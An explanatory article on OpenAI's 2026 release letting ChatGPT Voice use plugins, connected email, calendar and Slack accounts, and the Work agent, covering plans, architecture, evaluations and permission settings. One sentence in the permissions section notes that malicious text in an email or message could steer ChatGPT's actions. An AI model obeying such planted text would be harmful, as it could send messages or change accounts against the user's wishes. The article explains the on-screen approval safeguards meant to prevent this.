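# Agentic work features in ChatGPT Voice on mobile

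## What OpenAI released on 23 September 2026

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI added two features to ChatGPT Voice, the spoken interface for its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users can now ask it, on a phone or in a web browser, to use outside services such as an email account, a calendar or the workplace messaging service Slack. Plus and Pro subscribers can also use their voice to give longer tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for such work.

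OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the 23 September release in a few sentences. Live, the newest of the three options within ChatGPT Voice, now supports plugins on the web, iOS and Android. Voice is also available in Work on the web and on mobile, where users can ask for documents, presentations and spreadsheets, use connected apps, or have ChatGPT work in a browser. If the user ends the call before a task is done, it can continue in text. The account's existing app connections, permissions and usage limits still apply.

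OpenAI brought plugins and Work to ChatGPT Voice on both mobile and the web on the same day, but much of the press treated the release as a phone feature. The headline of Webrazzi's Turkish report, *OpenAI, ChatGPT'ye mobilde sesli komutlarla iş yapabilen ajan özellikleri ekledi* (2026), places the new agent features "on mobile". Сизов (2026), in *Мобільний додаток ChatGPT отримує функції голосового керування агентами*, told Ukrainian readers that the mobile app was getting voice control of agents. The emphasis on mobile is understandable because OpenAI's desktop app had offered something similar since July. The News International's *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026) opens by wrongly assigning plugins to phones and Work to the web.

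### Voice, Chat, Work and plugins

ChatGPT Voice runs inside an ordinary chat, so the user can listen, read the reply as text, or type when speaking is awkward. It is separate from ChatGPT Dictation, which turns a single recording into text for the user to edit and send. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the help page for the feature, users may find three options in their settings:

- **Live** runs on GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time ("full-duplex") and that pass harder questions to another model while the conversation goes on. It can search the web, draw on ChatGPT's memory of the user, and take typed text and images in the same chat. It has no video or screen sharing.
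- **Advanced** is the previous real-time experience. OpenAI now recommends it for the things Live lacks, mainly sharing video or a phone's screen.
- **Standard** works turn by turn. It transcribes what the user said and only then generates a reply.

OpenAI added all the September features to Live, so anyone with the setting on Advanced or Standard had to switch to Live to use them.

Chat and Work are two modes of the ChatGPT app. Chat is for questions and conversation. Work is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools such as apps, files or a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Work as able to break a complex project into smaller steps and stay with it for hours. The user can watch its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions. For example, a user might ask Chat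 aloud what a client said in yesterday's emails, then ask Work to turn those emails into a six-slide presentation. The two modes are less distinct than they were in July, because on 16 October OpenAI also enabled GPT-6 Pro in Chat to run several agents in parallel for eligible Pro users.

A connected app is an outside account, such as Gmail or Slack, that the user has authorised ChatGPT to use. A plugin is an add-on that gives ChatGPT instructions, tools, access to an outside service, or a combination of these. The Data plugin helps ChatGPT analyse a company's figures and build dashboards, but the user may still have to connect and authorise the sources that hold the figures. Similarly, asking for a plugin in Voice does not give ChatGPT access to an account the user has not connected. Some actions also need the user's approval, which on phones and the web must be given by tapping or clicking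 because Voice does not accept spoken approval.

### Who got which feature

OpenAI offers individuals Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans for ChatGPT. Go is the cheapest paid plan, and Pro comes in several versions with different allowances. Organisations buy Business, Enterprise or Edu plans, and their administrators can restrict what members use. The table combines information from OpenAI's release notes and Voice help page as of the end of October 2026.

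| Plan | Voice model in Live | Plugins by voice in Chat | Voice in Work on web and mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, a smaller version | Yes, those the plan supports | No |
| Go | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | Yes, those the plan supports | No |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pro | GPT-Live-1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Business | GPT-Live-1.1 | Yes, subject to workspace settings | Yes, if the user has access to both Voice and Work |
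| Enterprise and Edu | GPT-Live-1.1 on legacy plans | Yes, subject to workspace settings | Yes, if the user has access to both Voice and Work |

OpenAI limited Free and Go users to Voice in Chat. Voice in Work was available only to users who already had Work, which OpenAI had withheld from both plans on the web and mobile when it launched the agent in July. Сизов correctly reported that Plus and Pro users could use the Work tab on their phones to create documents, draft emails or summarise Slack messages, and added that Free and Go users would be able to work with plugins and connected apps. The second statement describes Voice in Chat, but because the headline was about controlling agents by voice, readers could easily conclude that free users got the Work agent too.

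Free users did gain something. On 27 October, for example, OpenAI released plugins for iCloud Mail and Calendar on every plan, and these can find emails, check a schedule and update calendar events. A Free user with a connected iCloud account should therefore be able to ask Live about tomorrow's appointments. The same user cannot tell Work, from the phone, to research those appointments and write a briefing document. (The restriction OpenAI stated covers the web and mobile. It released the desktop app's switch between Chat and Work to all plans on 16 July, which probably adds to the confusion.)

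Two weeks before Go subscribers could use plugins by voice, OpenAI moved them from the full GPT-Live-1 model to the mini version that Free users had, as part of a wider revision of Voice limits. OpenAI left Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces out of the July launch of Live, but by the end of October it was offering Voice to eligible workspaces.

### From GPT-Live to spoken tasks

The September release joined two products that OpenAI had launched a day apart in July. The main steps, with dates from OpenAI's release notes, were these:

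- **8 July 2026:** OpenAI launches GPT-Live-1 for paid users of ChatGPT Voice and GPT-Live-1 mini for Free users, on the web, iOS and Android.
- **9 July:** ChatGPT Work begins to reach paid plans other than Go on the web and mobile. Pro, Enterprise and Edu come first, with Plus and Business to follow over the next days. OpenAI also replaces its directory of apps with one of plugins.
- **23 July:** Voice arrives in Work, and in the programming agent Codex, but only in the desktop app.
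- **7 August:** Live gains file uploads and Projects, which are folders of related chats, sources and instructions.
- **9 September:** Users can choose which model does the harder searching and reasoning behind a Voice conversation, with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra among the options.
- **23 September:** Live gains plugins, and Voice arrives in Work on the web and mobile.
- **15 October:** GPT-Live-1.1 and its smaller version, Quip, begin to reach users, with more natural accents across languages and a wider range of short phrases to signal that a search is under way.

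When GPT-Live launched in July, the technology news site Thurrott noted that its models did not yet support connected apps or plugins. In its announcement, OpenAI presented GPT-Live as a step towards using voice for longer and more agentic work, so with the September release it was carrying out a plan it had already published.

Before that release, Plus subscribers could use both Live and Work on a phone, but not together. Live could talk, search the web and, from August, discuss an uploaded file, but it could not access Gmail. Work could access Gmail and write documents, but on a phone it took instructions in text. Directing Work by voice required the desktop app. Android Authority reported in July that desktop users could control the computer and direct several agents in one spoken conversation. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, called the missing plugins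 "a big disconnect" for people who used Voice.

The September release added little to what Work could do. Since July, Work had been able to produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations and use connected apps in response to typed requests. By 25 August, Plus and Pro users could also have its browser complete tasks on some websites that require a login, from a phone or the web. Сизов and Webrazzi both included in their accounts of the release the ability to start a task on the move and continue it at a desk. That ability relies on the syncing of cloud-based Work conversations across web, mobile and desktop, which OpenAI had offered since 16 July. The change for phone users was that they could now make requests by voice. This is a smaller change than "agent features come to mobile" suggests, but it may determine whether someone who is walking or cooking uses the agent at all.

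Hall listed another improvement that day, saying that all three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models (Astra, the most capable, and the smaller Sol and Luna) could now power Voice. OpenAI's entry for 23 September does not mention models. Astra had already been available to Voice for two weeks. Sol and Luna had reached Work and Codex only the day before, and OpenAI described them as separate from the models in Chat. Most likely, a spoken task in Work could use any of the three, but a spoken question in Chat could not yet use Sol or Luna. In both modes, these models work in the background on the search, reasoning or task while GPT-Live handles the conversation.

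### The position in early December 2026

On 10 November, OpenAI announced in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, that it would retire Advanced and Standard on 11 December, reducing the three Voice options to one. It said it was doing so because voice use had almost doubled since July, nearly everyone using voice in ChatGPT was now using GPT-Live, and a single option would be simpler and let it concentrate on improving that model. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, and its figures cover all voice use, so they do not show how many people direct Work by speaking.

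People who still have one of the older options selected will move to Live automatically and keep their earlier voice conversations in their chat history, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). On 30 November, 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026) also reported the automatic switch and the 11 December cutoff, which it said applies to custom GPTs too. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and OpenAI had said in September that it would offer a way to migrate them to plugins. Plugins are therefore becoming the standard way to customise ChatGPT as well as to connect it to other services, and Live has been able to use them since September.

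OpenAI also added newer models to Work after the release, GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September and GPT-6.1 Terra in late October. *GPT-6.2*, an OpenAI product documentation page, covers the arrival of a still newer generation in Work. A task started by voice in December may therefore run on a model that wasn't available on release day, so early impressions of the feature may be out of date.

Only live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced after the December date, until GPT-Live can do both. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI had given no timeframe for that. Since OpenAI lists plugins and Work only under Live, a Plus subscriber cannot yet point the phone's camera at a whiteboard during a call and have Work write up what is on it. The closest alternative is to attach a photo of the whiteboard to the Live conversation.

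## How the voice model holds a conversation and hands over tasks

Standard, Advanced and Live are three designs for a chatbot that talks, and OpenAI built each newer one partly to fix the faults of the one before it.

### From a chain of models to continuous speech

OpenAI added voice conversations to ChatGPT's mobile apps in September 2023 for Plus and Enterprise subscribers. Sunny K S, in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, describes that original system, now called Standard, as three models working in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's words, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. The system was slow because each model had to wait for the one before it. It also lost the speaker's tone, so if someone said "fine" in a way that meant the opposite, the language model received only the word.

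One advantage of the chain was that OpenAI could change the language model in the middle. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July, it published a sample Standard conversation that ran on GPT-5.5 Instant, a model far newer than the voice feature.

Advanced, which arrived in 2024, replaced the chain with a single model, GPT-4o, that took in and produced audio. The model could pick up how quickly someone was speaking, and replies came sooner. But it still took turns. GPT-4o started on a reply only after a much smaller model, called a turn detector, had waited for silence and determined that the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), explains that this was hard to get right because the detector could cut the user off by guessing too early or make the assistant feel sluggish by guessing too late. Background noise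 could also interfere with it.

This was irritating in conversation and probably worse for giving instructions, because people often pause in the middle of them. If someone says "email the landlord about the boiler" and stops to remember the repair date, Advanced may start to answer before they can continue. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the older design also couldn't begin a web search until the user stopped talking, even if the first sentence had made clear what to look up.

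Advanced also lost the chain's advantage. The same model worked out the answer and spoke it, so OpenAI could not make spoken answers much smarter without a new audio model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that paid voice sessions still ran on GPT-4o, then GPT-4o mini, when typed chats could use GPT-5.1.

GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, rather than waiting for its turn. If it is suggesting places for a day out and the user says "somewhere indoors", it can change its answer halfway through. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is talking, or stay quiet if asked.

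GPT-Live still has to judge whether a silence means the user has finished or is thinking, and it sometimes gets this wrong. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, therefore goes too far in arguing that this design makes guessing about the end of a turn unnecessary. GPT-Live does have more to go on than a silence detector, since it follows the conversation itself. A wrong guess should also be less disruptive, because GPT-Live can hear that the user is still talking and can stop.

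Two-way speech leaves little room for delay, so OpenAI sends audio between the user's device and the voice model separately from searches, app requests and other work. Uberti and Malkani explain that a slow search can delay its own result but cannot make the voice stutter. They report that 95 percent of the time, the new system delivers audio at least as smoothly as the old system's median. They also cut the network round trips needed to set up a call's audio from six to one.

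During a long call, the record of the conversation can outgrow the voice model's context limit, the most conversation it can hold. To handle this, OpenAI starts a second copy of the model, gives it a shortened version of the conversation, and switches to it once it has caught up. The user should hear no gap, but the shortened version may well leave out some detail from early in the call. The method doesn't always work, since OpenAI's help page still lists reaching the context limit as one reason a call may end.

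### How GPT-Live passes on a request

Delegation is the step in which GPT-Live gives a question or task to another model, the background model. Suppose someone asks Live, "Is the science museum open on Monday, and what's on?" The launch announcement and the engineers' account together suggest this sequence:

1. When the call starts, before the user has asked for anything, OpenAI's server opens a session with the background model and loads the conversation so far into it. This saves time later.
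2. GPT-Live hears the question and recognises that it needs current information. Because calling for help is one of the actions it can choose at any moment, it need not wait for a formal end to the user's turn.
3. GPT-Live passes on the request, and the background model searches the web or uses whatever other tools it needs.
4. GPT-Live keeps talking or listening. It may say that it is looking, or answer something simpler. It can have several tasks running in the background.
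5. The background model returns its findings, and GPT-Live works them into the conversation.

The session with the background model stays open for the whole call, so a follow-up such as "What about Tuesday?" can go to a session that already contains the user's earlier question about Monday.

OpenAI describes the handover in more detail in its instructions for developers who build their own products on GPT-Live. In one of the two arrangements it offers, the signal to delegate does not contain the text of the task, so the developer's software has to assemble the request from the transcript and any other information it has about the conversation. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex prompts the agent to reply in two short spoken sentences, then sends that text back to the voice model. ChatGPT may work differently internally. If it works similarly, delegated requests pass through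 text, much as everything did in the 2023 chain, and the background model may miss the user's tone or an incorrect name in the transcript.

The second step is probably the most delicate, because the weaker model has to recognise when it needs the stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), its safety report on the voice models, describes them as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. Without delegation, they also lack broad access to tools and cannot run code. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model's page for developers, lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 July 2025. If GPT-Live answers a question about recent events without delegating it, the user may get a fluent answer that is more than a year out of date. Explicitly asking it to search the web is a sensible precaution.

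Time is the other constraint. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can keep a conversation going only briefly while a slow background model works, and say they adjusted reasoning effort and output limits, among other things, to return results sooner. A spoken question may therefore get a less thorough answer than the same question typed, though OpenAI has since given users more control over this. Delay matters less in Work, where a user who asks for a report expects to wait and can end the call.

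### The models behind the voice

Separating the two jobs restored the flexibility that OpenAI had lost with Advanced. GPT-Live needs to know when to ask for help and how to speak the answer. It doesn't need to know how the other model reached that answer, so OpenAI can connect a better background model without retraining the voice. OpenAI has since changed each half on its own. On 9 September it offered new background models while keeping GPT-Live-1, and on 15 October it replaced GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1 without announcing any change to the background models. (Developers got the newer voice model on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).)

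At launch, all delegated work went to GPT-5.5. Paid users could choose Instant, which used the faster GPT-5.5 Instant, or Medium or High, which used GPT-5.5 Thinking with increasing effort. GPT-Live-1 mini, the free version, used only GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI promised to update the background model as new ones came out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day after GPT-Live, but OpenAI didn't announce GPT-5.6 for Voice until two months later.

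In that 9 September announcement, OpenAI also replaced the three levels with the same model and effort controls as in typed chat. Voice therefore seems to offer whatever the typed version of each mode offers. This is the main reason to think that, from 23 September, Voice could use all three GPT-6 models in Work but could not yet use Sol or Luna in Chat.

The available model also depended on the user's plan. Notebookcheck reported that in early September Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex but needed a Pro plan to use it in Chat, where their best option was GPT-5.6 Sol. If that was still true on 23 September, a Plus subscriber using Live got GPT-5.6 for a question in Chat but could get GPT-6 for a task in Work.

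GPT-5.6 also came in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, so "Sol" alone could mean either generation. Sol is also the name of one of ChatGPT's voices.

On 7 October OpenAI began moving Chat itself to GPT-6. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users began getting GPT-6 Luna the next day. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option. The release note does not mention Voice, but if its controls are still the same as in typed chat, spoken questions moved to GPT-6 as well. The table lists the models in order, with "probably" wherever an entry depends on this reasoning.

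| From (2026) | Voice model | Background model in Chat | Background model in Work, web and mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Voice not yet available |
| 9 September | GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on plan | Voice not yet available |
| 23 September | GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1 mini | Probably still GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra | Probably GPT-6 Astra, Sol or Luna |
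| 7 October | GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1 mini | Probably GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go | Probably the same, plus GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 15 October | GPT-Live-1.1 or GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | No change announced | Probably also GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October |

By early December, GPT-6.2 was also available in Work. The model list in Work is therefore the best guide to which model a spoken task will use, and the list in Chat is the best guide for a spoken question.

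### OpenAI's launch evaluations

In July, OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced in one test of conversation and three of ability. In the conversation test, people held matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with the old and new systems and compared them on turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. *ChatGPT's voice feature gets another upgrade!* (Rocky, 2026) reports the results from OpenAI's charts. GPT-Live-1 had a preference rate of 75.7 percent and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference from Advanced. (SiliconANGLE gives 75.5 percent for GPT-Live-1, which is probably a mistake.) GPT-Live-1 scored 4.96 for conversational flow and 5.19 for enjoyment, compared with 4.33 and 4.47 for mini and 3.80 and 3.82 for Advanced.

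Two of the ability tests are established benchmarks. GPQA consists of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The figures, again from Rocky, are percentages:

| System | Background model | GPQA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | None | 45.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 Instant | 74.9 | 31.6 |
| GPT-Live-1, Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | 76.5 | 35.1 |
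| GPT-Live-1, Medium | GPT-5.5 Thinking, medium effort | 81.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-Live-1, High | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort | 84.2 | 75.2 |

The table helps explain the very large gains over Advanced. The last three rows use the same voice model, but the BrowseComp score more than doubles as the background model changes and runs at higher effort. GPT-Live-1 mini and GPT-Live-1 at Instant use different voice models with the same background model, and their scores are within four points on both tests. So the background model explains most of the difference in research ability among GPT-Live versions, while the larger voice model seems to matter more for how pleasant the conversation is. Go subscribers, whom OpenAI moved to the mini version in September, may have noticed the change more in conversation than in the quality of web searches.

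The remaining test, τ³-Voice Telecom, has a voice agent handle telephone support conversations with a simulated customer. Rocky estimates from the chart that GPT-Live-1 completed roughly 60 percent of tasks at Medium and High, against about 30 percent for Advanced. This test is the closest to what people do with Voice in Work, because the agent has to carry a task through several exchanges. But OpenAI used its own variant, in which its latest reasoning models simulate the customer, so these figures aren't comparable with other companies' results on the public version.

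A comparison with Advanced can show that ChatGPT Voice improved, but not how GPT-Live compares with Google's Gemini Live or any other rival. Advanced was also easy to beat, because it dated from 2024 and could do almost no research of the kind BrowseComp tests. For people deciding whether to speak or type a task, a comparison with GPT-5.5 answering typed questions would have been more useful, because it would show how much, if anything, is lost when a request passes through the voice model. The July tests also predate plugins in Live, so they don't show whether GPT-Live finds the right email or puts a meeting on the right day.

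OpenAI published more evidence when it opened the voice model to developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1, again one of OpenAI's own models, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a model handles pauses, interruptions and short acknowledgements. GPT-Live-1 also ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer service, when OpenAI paired it with GPT-6 Astra. A different background model might have produced a different ranking. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI chose to publish this customer's result, but it does concern the fault that full-duplex speech should fix.

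### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has said much more about the system around GPT-Live than about the model itself. At launch, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* listed the model's size, architectural details, training data and response times among the things OpenAI had not disclosed. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public, licensed and user-provided material. In their later account, the engineers promise responses in under a second but give no measured times.

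Uberti and Malkani mention in that account that the voice model stores attention keys and values for the tokens it has already processed. Tokens are the small units into which language models divide their input, and attention is the method most of them use to relate these units to one another. GPT-Live is therefore probably closely related to text models such as GPT-5.5, but processes a steady stream of audio instead of written messages. OpenAI has not confirmed this inference.

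Other developers had already built both parts of the design, a full-duplex voice model and a separate model for reasoning. Kyutai, a French laboratory, released Moshi in 2024 and described it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. In January 2026 Nvidia released PersonaPlex, which builds on Moshi and has publicly available weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni divides the work between a "thinker" that produces text and a "talker" that produces speech, but Alibaba trained the two as one system. In TML-Interaction-Small, Thinking Machines Lab paired a model for live interaction with a separate one that reasons in the background.

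GPT-Live looks closest to the last of these. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 in July and paired it with GPT-6 Astra in September, and developers can connect it to models from other companies. Alibaba trained its thinker and talker together, but OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-Live together with every model it connects to. OpenAI more likely trained it to delegate in general and to speak whatever text comes back. If so, the voice model has no special insight into the work it reports on, and it might sound confident about a result that the background model had hedged, unless the text includes the hedge.

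### Noise, pauses and inexact transcripts

OpenAI says background noise, long pauses and other people's voices can make Live interrupt or stop speaking. It suggests using headphones, moving somewhere quieter or, on an iPhone, turning on Voice Isolation during the call. A user who wants to think aloud can begin by saying "Wait until I ask you to respond", but a long pause or a stray sound may still cause Live to respond.

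OpenAI designed Live mode mainly for one person at a time, and it may respond when people in the room are talking to each other. In a call with Work, a colleague's remark could in principle become part of the instructions, so it helps to mute the microphone during side conversations.

OpenAI tuned GPT-Live for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT and warned at launch that it could have foreign-sounding accents and gaps in fluency in others. GPT-Live-1.1 made accents more natural. If Live detects the wrong language, users can set the one they speak most often. Before launch, OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside Advanced on a growing share of real calls. During this test, Uberti and Malkani found that connecting a user to distant servers could slow both the start of a call and the conversation itself.

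The written record has errors because people and GPT-Live can talk at once, while the chat has to show one message after another. OpenAI's server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking. Until it does, the newest message's wording, timing and speaker can change. The server may leave out a brief "okay" from ChatGPT, and it tries to keep ChatGPT's displayed answers in one piece when the user speaks during them. Uberti and Malkani call the final version an "authoritative record of what was said", but according to the help page, Voice transcripts are not verbatim.

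A user who finds a mistake in a finished document therefore can't always tell from the transcript whether GPT-Live misheard the request or the background model misunderstood it. OpenAI has also said it is working on fuller answers and better continuity between conversations, as EconoTimes reported in November, so the company knows that Live's replies can seem thin compared with the older options.

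When names, dates or figures have to be right, the user can type them into the chat during the call or switch to ChatGPT Dictation.

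## How Voice uses email, calendars, Slack and other connected apps

Before ChatGPT Voice can read an email or move a meeting, the user must manually select Live in the Voice settings, install a plugin for the service, and sign in to the account ChatGPT should use.

### Connecting an app and asking for something

The plugin directory is in ChatGPT's sidebar on phones, the web and the desktop. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, installing a plugin may start the connection to an outside account. The service then shows its own sign-in page and lists the requested permissions.

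Those permissions can be broader than people expect. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT requests Gmail permission to read, compose and send email, with only immediate permanent deletion ruled out. For Google Calendar, it requests more than read-only access. Users can't accept only some of these permissions. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells anyone who gets an error when connecting Google apps to go back and choose "Select all".

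Someone who only wants to ask about emails still has to give ChatGPT the technical ability to send them. The user then relies on ChatGPT's own permission settings and the plugin's limits to restrict what ChatGPT can do. The plugin may do less than Google allows. For example, Timms (2026) writes in *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT* that the Gmail connection does not delete or file messages.

Suppose the user has connected Google Calendar and asks, "Am I free after three tomorrow?" GPT-Live detects that it needs the calendar and, if plugins work like web search, passes the question to the background model. ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, so the user doesn't have to name the plugin. The plugin checks the calendar with the access the user has already granted. GPT-Live then speaks the answer, and the text appears in the chat. OpenAI says Voice uses the time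 zone of the phone or browser to interpret "tomorrow", so it helps for a traveller to give the date and city.

A plugin can access only what the user's own account can. In Slack, for example, ChatGPT can summarise only the channels and threads the user has access to. An employer may add further limits, and OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* says that a Slack administrator may need to approve new permissions before staff can grant them.

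Files are likely to confuse users because ChatGPT's Library can show files from Google Drive, Dropbox and similar services, but Live cannot find or add anything from Library. To discuss a Drive file by voice, the user has to ask for it through the Google Drive app or attach it by hand.

### Reading and acting

ChatGPT reads when it retrieves information without changing the account, and acts when it changes something in the outside service, for example by sending a message or moving an event. The table draws on the short descriptions in OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* and *Outlook Email and Calendar app for ChatGPT*, on OpenAI's list of Slack actions, on Timms's guide to Gmail, and on the iCloud release note.

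| App | Reading | Drafting or acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Find emails and pull out details | Draft replies; send a reply the user approves |
| Google Calendar | Check availability | Create events |
| Slack | Find conversations and summarise them | Draft messages; where an administrator allows it, join channels, create reminders, upload files or update the user's profile |
| Outlook Email | Search messages and look up people | Draft replies; manage contacts, where the account supports it |
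| iCloud Mail | Find emails and catch up on the inbox | None mentioned at launch |
| iCloud Calendar | Check the schedule | Update events |

Drafting falls between the two. Writing a reply in the chat doesn't change the user's mailbox, but saving it there as a draft does, even though nobody else can see it yet. OpenAI suggests asking for a drafted reply with Outlook, but the only actions it describes for the Outlook email app concern contacts, so the user may have to copy the text into Outlook and send it from there.

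### Permission settings and "low-risk" actions

ChatGPT's app permissions determine when it asks before using access it already has. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every account or app offers all of them:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
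- **Allow low-risk actions:** It also makes low-risk changes without asking. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** It carries out any supported action without further prompts.

The default permission setting is "Allow low-risk actions." Users can change it under Settings > Plugins > Permissions, and some apps and accounts can have their own setting. OpenAI offers "Allow all actions" only for some individual apps or accounts, not in the general menu. It labels this option as elevated risk, partly because malicious text in an email or message could influence what ChatGPT does.

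OpenAI does not define "low-risk". The closest it comes is saying that an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email or invitation, creating or editing a file or record, changing sharing settings, and making a purchase.

Taken literally, that covers almost every change a plugin can make, since most actions are meant to change another service. But "Allow low-risk actions" must let some changes go ahead without a prompt, or it would do the same as "Allow read actions", which OpenAI offers as a separate setting. Those changes are probably small and easy to reverse, such as setting a private reminder, but the user can't be sure beforehand. "Allow read actions" is the better choice for anyone who wants ChatGPT to ask before every change.

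On 14 September, OpenAI applied the default to new connections in Health, the part of ChatGPT that holds a user's health information. ChatGPT could then use the data without asking each time, but in OpenAI's example, emailing a training plan based on it to a running partner counted as a sensitive action. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70 percent of Health users had already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. This suggests that most of them are comfortable with ChatGPT reading their data, but not necessarily with it sending things on their behalf.

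### Approving an action on screen

When an action needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline the action or allow it once. The card may also offer to allow future low-risk actions on the same account, or to "always allow" supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" to members of organisation-managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without showing a card.

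OpenAI's strictest rules apply to financial transactions. *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that a user who trades assets through a plugin must confirm each transaction separately, regardless of any saved permissions, in a process the financial provider controls.

On the web and phones, the user has to tap or click to answer the card, even during a Live conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain why a spoken "yes, send it" isn't accepted, but the reason may be that Live has difficulty with noise and bystanders. A writer for PhoneArena left an earlier version of ChatGPT's voice mode running and asked his mother to make tea, and ChatGPT began giving him a recipe. If a stray remark like that could approve an email, ChatGPT might send a draft the user hadn't finished.

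Full-duplex speech probably makes this problem harder, because people often say "yeah" or "okay" while listening to show that they are following. If spoken approval counted, GPT-Live would have to distinguish an "okay" that means "go on" from one that means "send it". A tap on a labelled button is much less ambiguous. The screen is also a better place to check details, because two colleagues called Chris sound identical when ChatGPT reads out their names.

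Voice stops being hands-free when an action needs the user's approval. A Live conversation can continue while the phone is locked, and ChatGPT Voice also works in CarPlay, Apple's system for using iPhone apps on a car's screen. But OpenAI tells drivers to avoid interacting with the device while the car is moving, so a driver who wants to send a reply that needs approval should wait until the car has stopped. The approval requirement may be hardest on people who use Voice because they have difficulty seeing or touching a screen.

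Frequent prompts also have drawbacks. In a request on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user complains about having to confirm every small update to pages in Notion, a note-taking and project-management service. The user asks for the option to allow one specific action, or bulk updates for half an hour. The complaint applies to Voice too, although the request isn't about it. Someone who approves the same kind of change many times a day may stop reading the cards, which would defeat their purpose.

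Because users can't confirm each message aloud, some who want to send messages without touching the phone may choose "always allow" where ChatGPT offers it. ChatGPT could then send a message without any confirmation, which is riskier than reading the message back and accepting a spoken "yes".

On-screen approval still seems right for sending messages and spending money, because one tap is a minor inconvenience compared with an email to the wrong client. The case for it is weaker for changes the user can easily reverse, such as moving a private calendar entry. ChatGPT could read out the new time and accept a spoken answer.

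### An illustrative example

Dana, an imaginary Plus subscriber, is walking to the station with her phone in her pocket. She has connected Slack and Gmail, left the default permission on, and started a Live conversation.

1. **She asks for a summary.** "What's happened in the website-launch channel since this morning?" ChatGPT reads the channel and tells her that the launch has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. This only involves reading, so it needs no approval under the default setting.
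2. **She asks for a draft.** "Find Priya's last email and draft a reply saying we launch on Thursday." ChatGPT finds the email and writes a reply in the chat. Dana asks to hear it and has one sentence changed. She still hasn't touched the phone.
3. **She asks ChatGPT to send it.** **This is the point at which Dana must look at her phone.** ChatGPT shows an approval card. She checks the account, the recipient and the message, then taps to allow or decline.
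4. **ChatGPT sends the email** and tells her so. If the message matters, she can also check Gmail's Sent folder.

The third step is also Dana's last chance to catch an earlier mistake. If ChatGPT misread the Slack channel and the launch is really on Friday, the draft will contain the wrong day. Hearing the draft read aloud won't reveal the error, so she would have to check the original Slack message.

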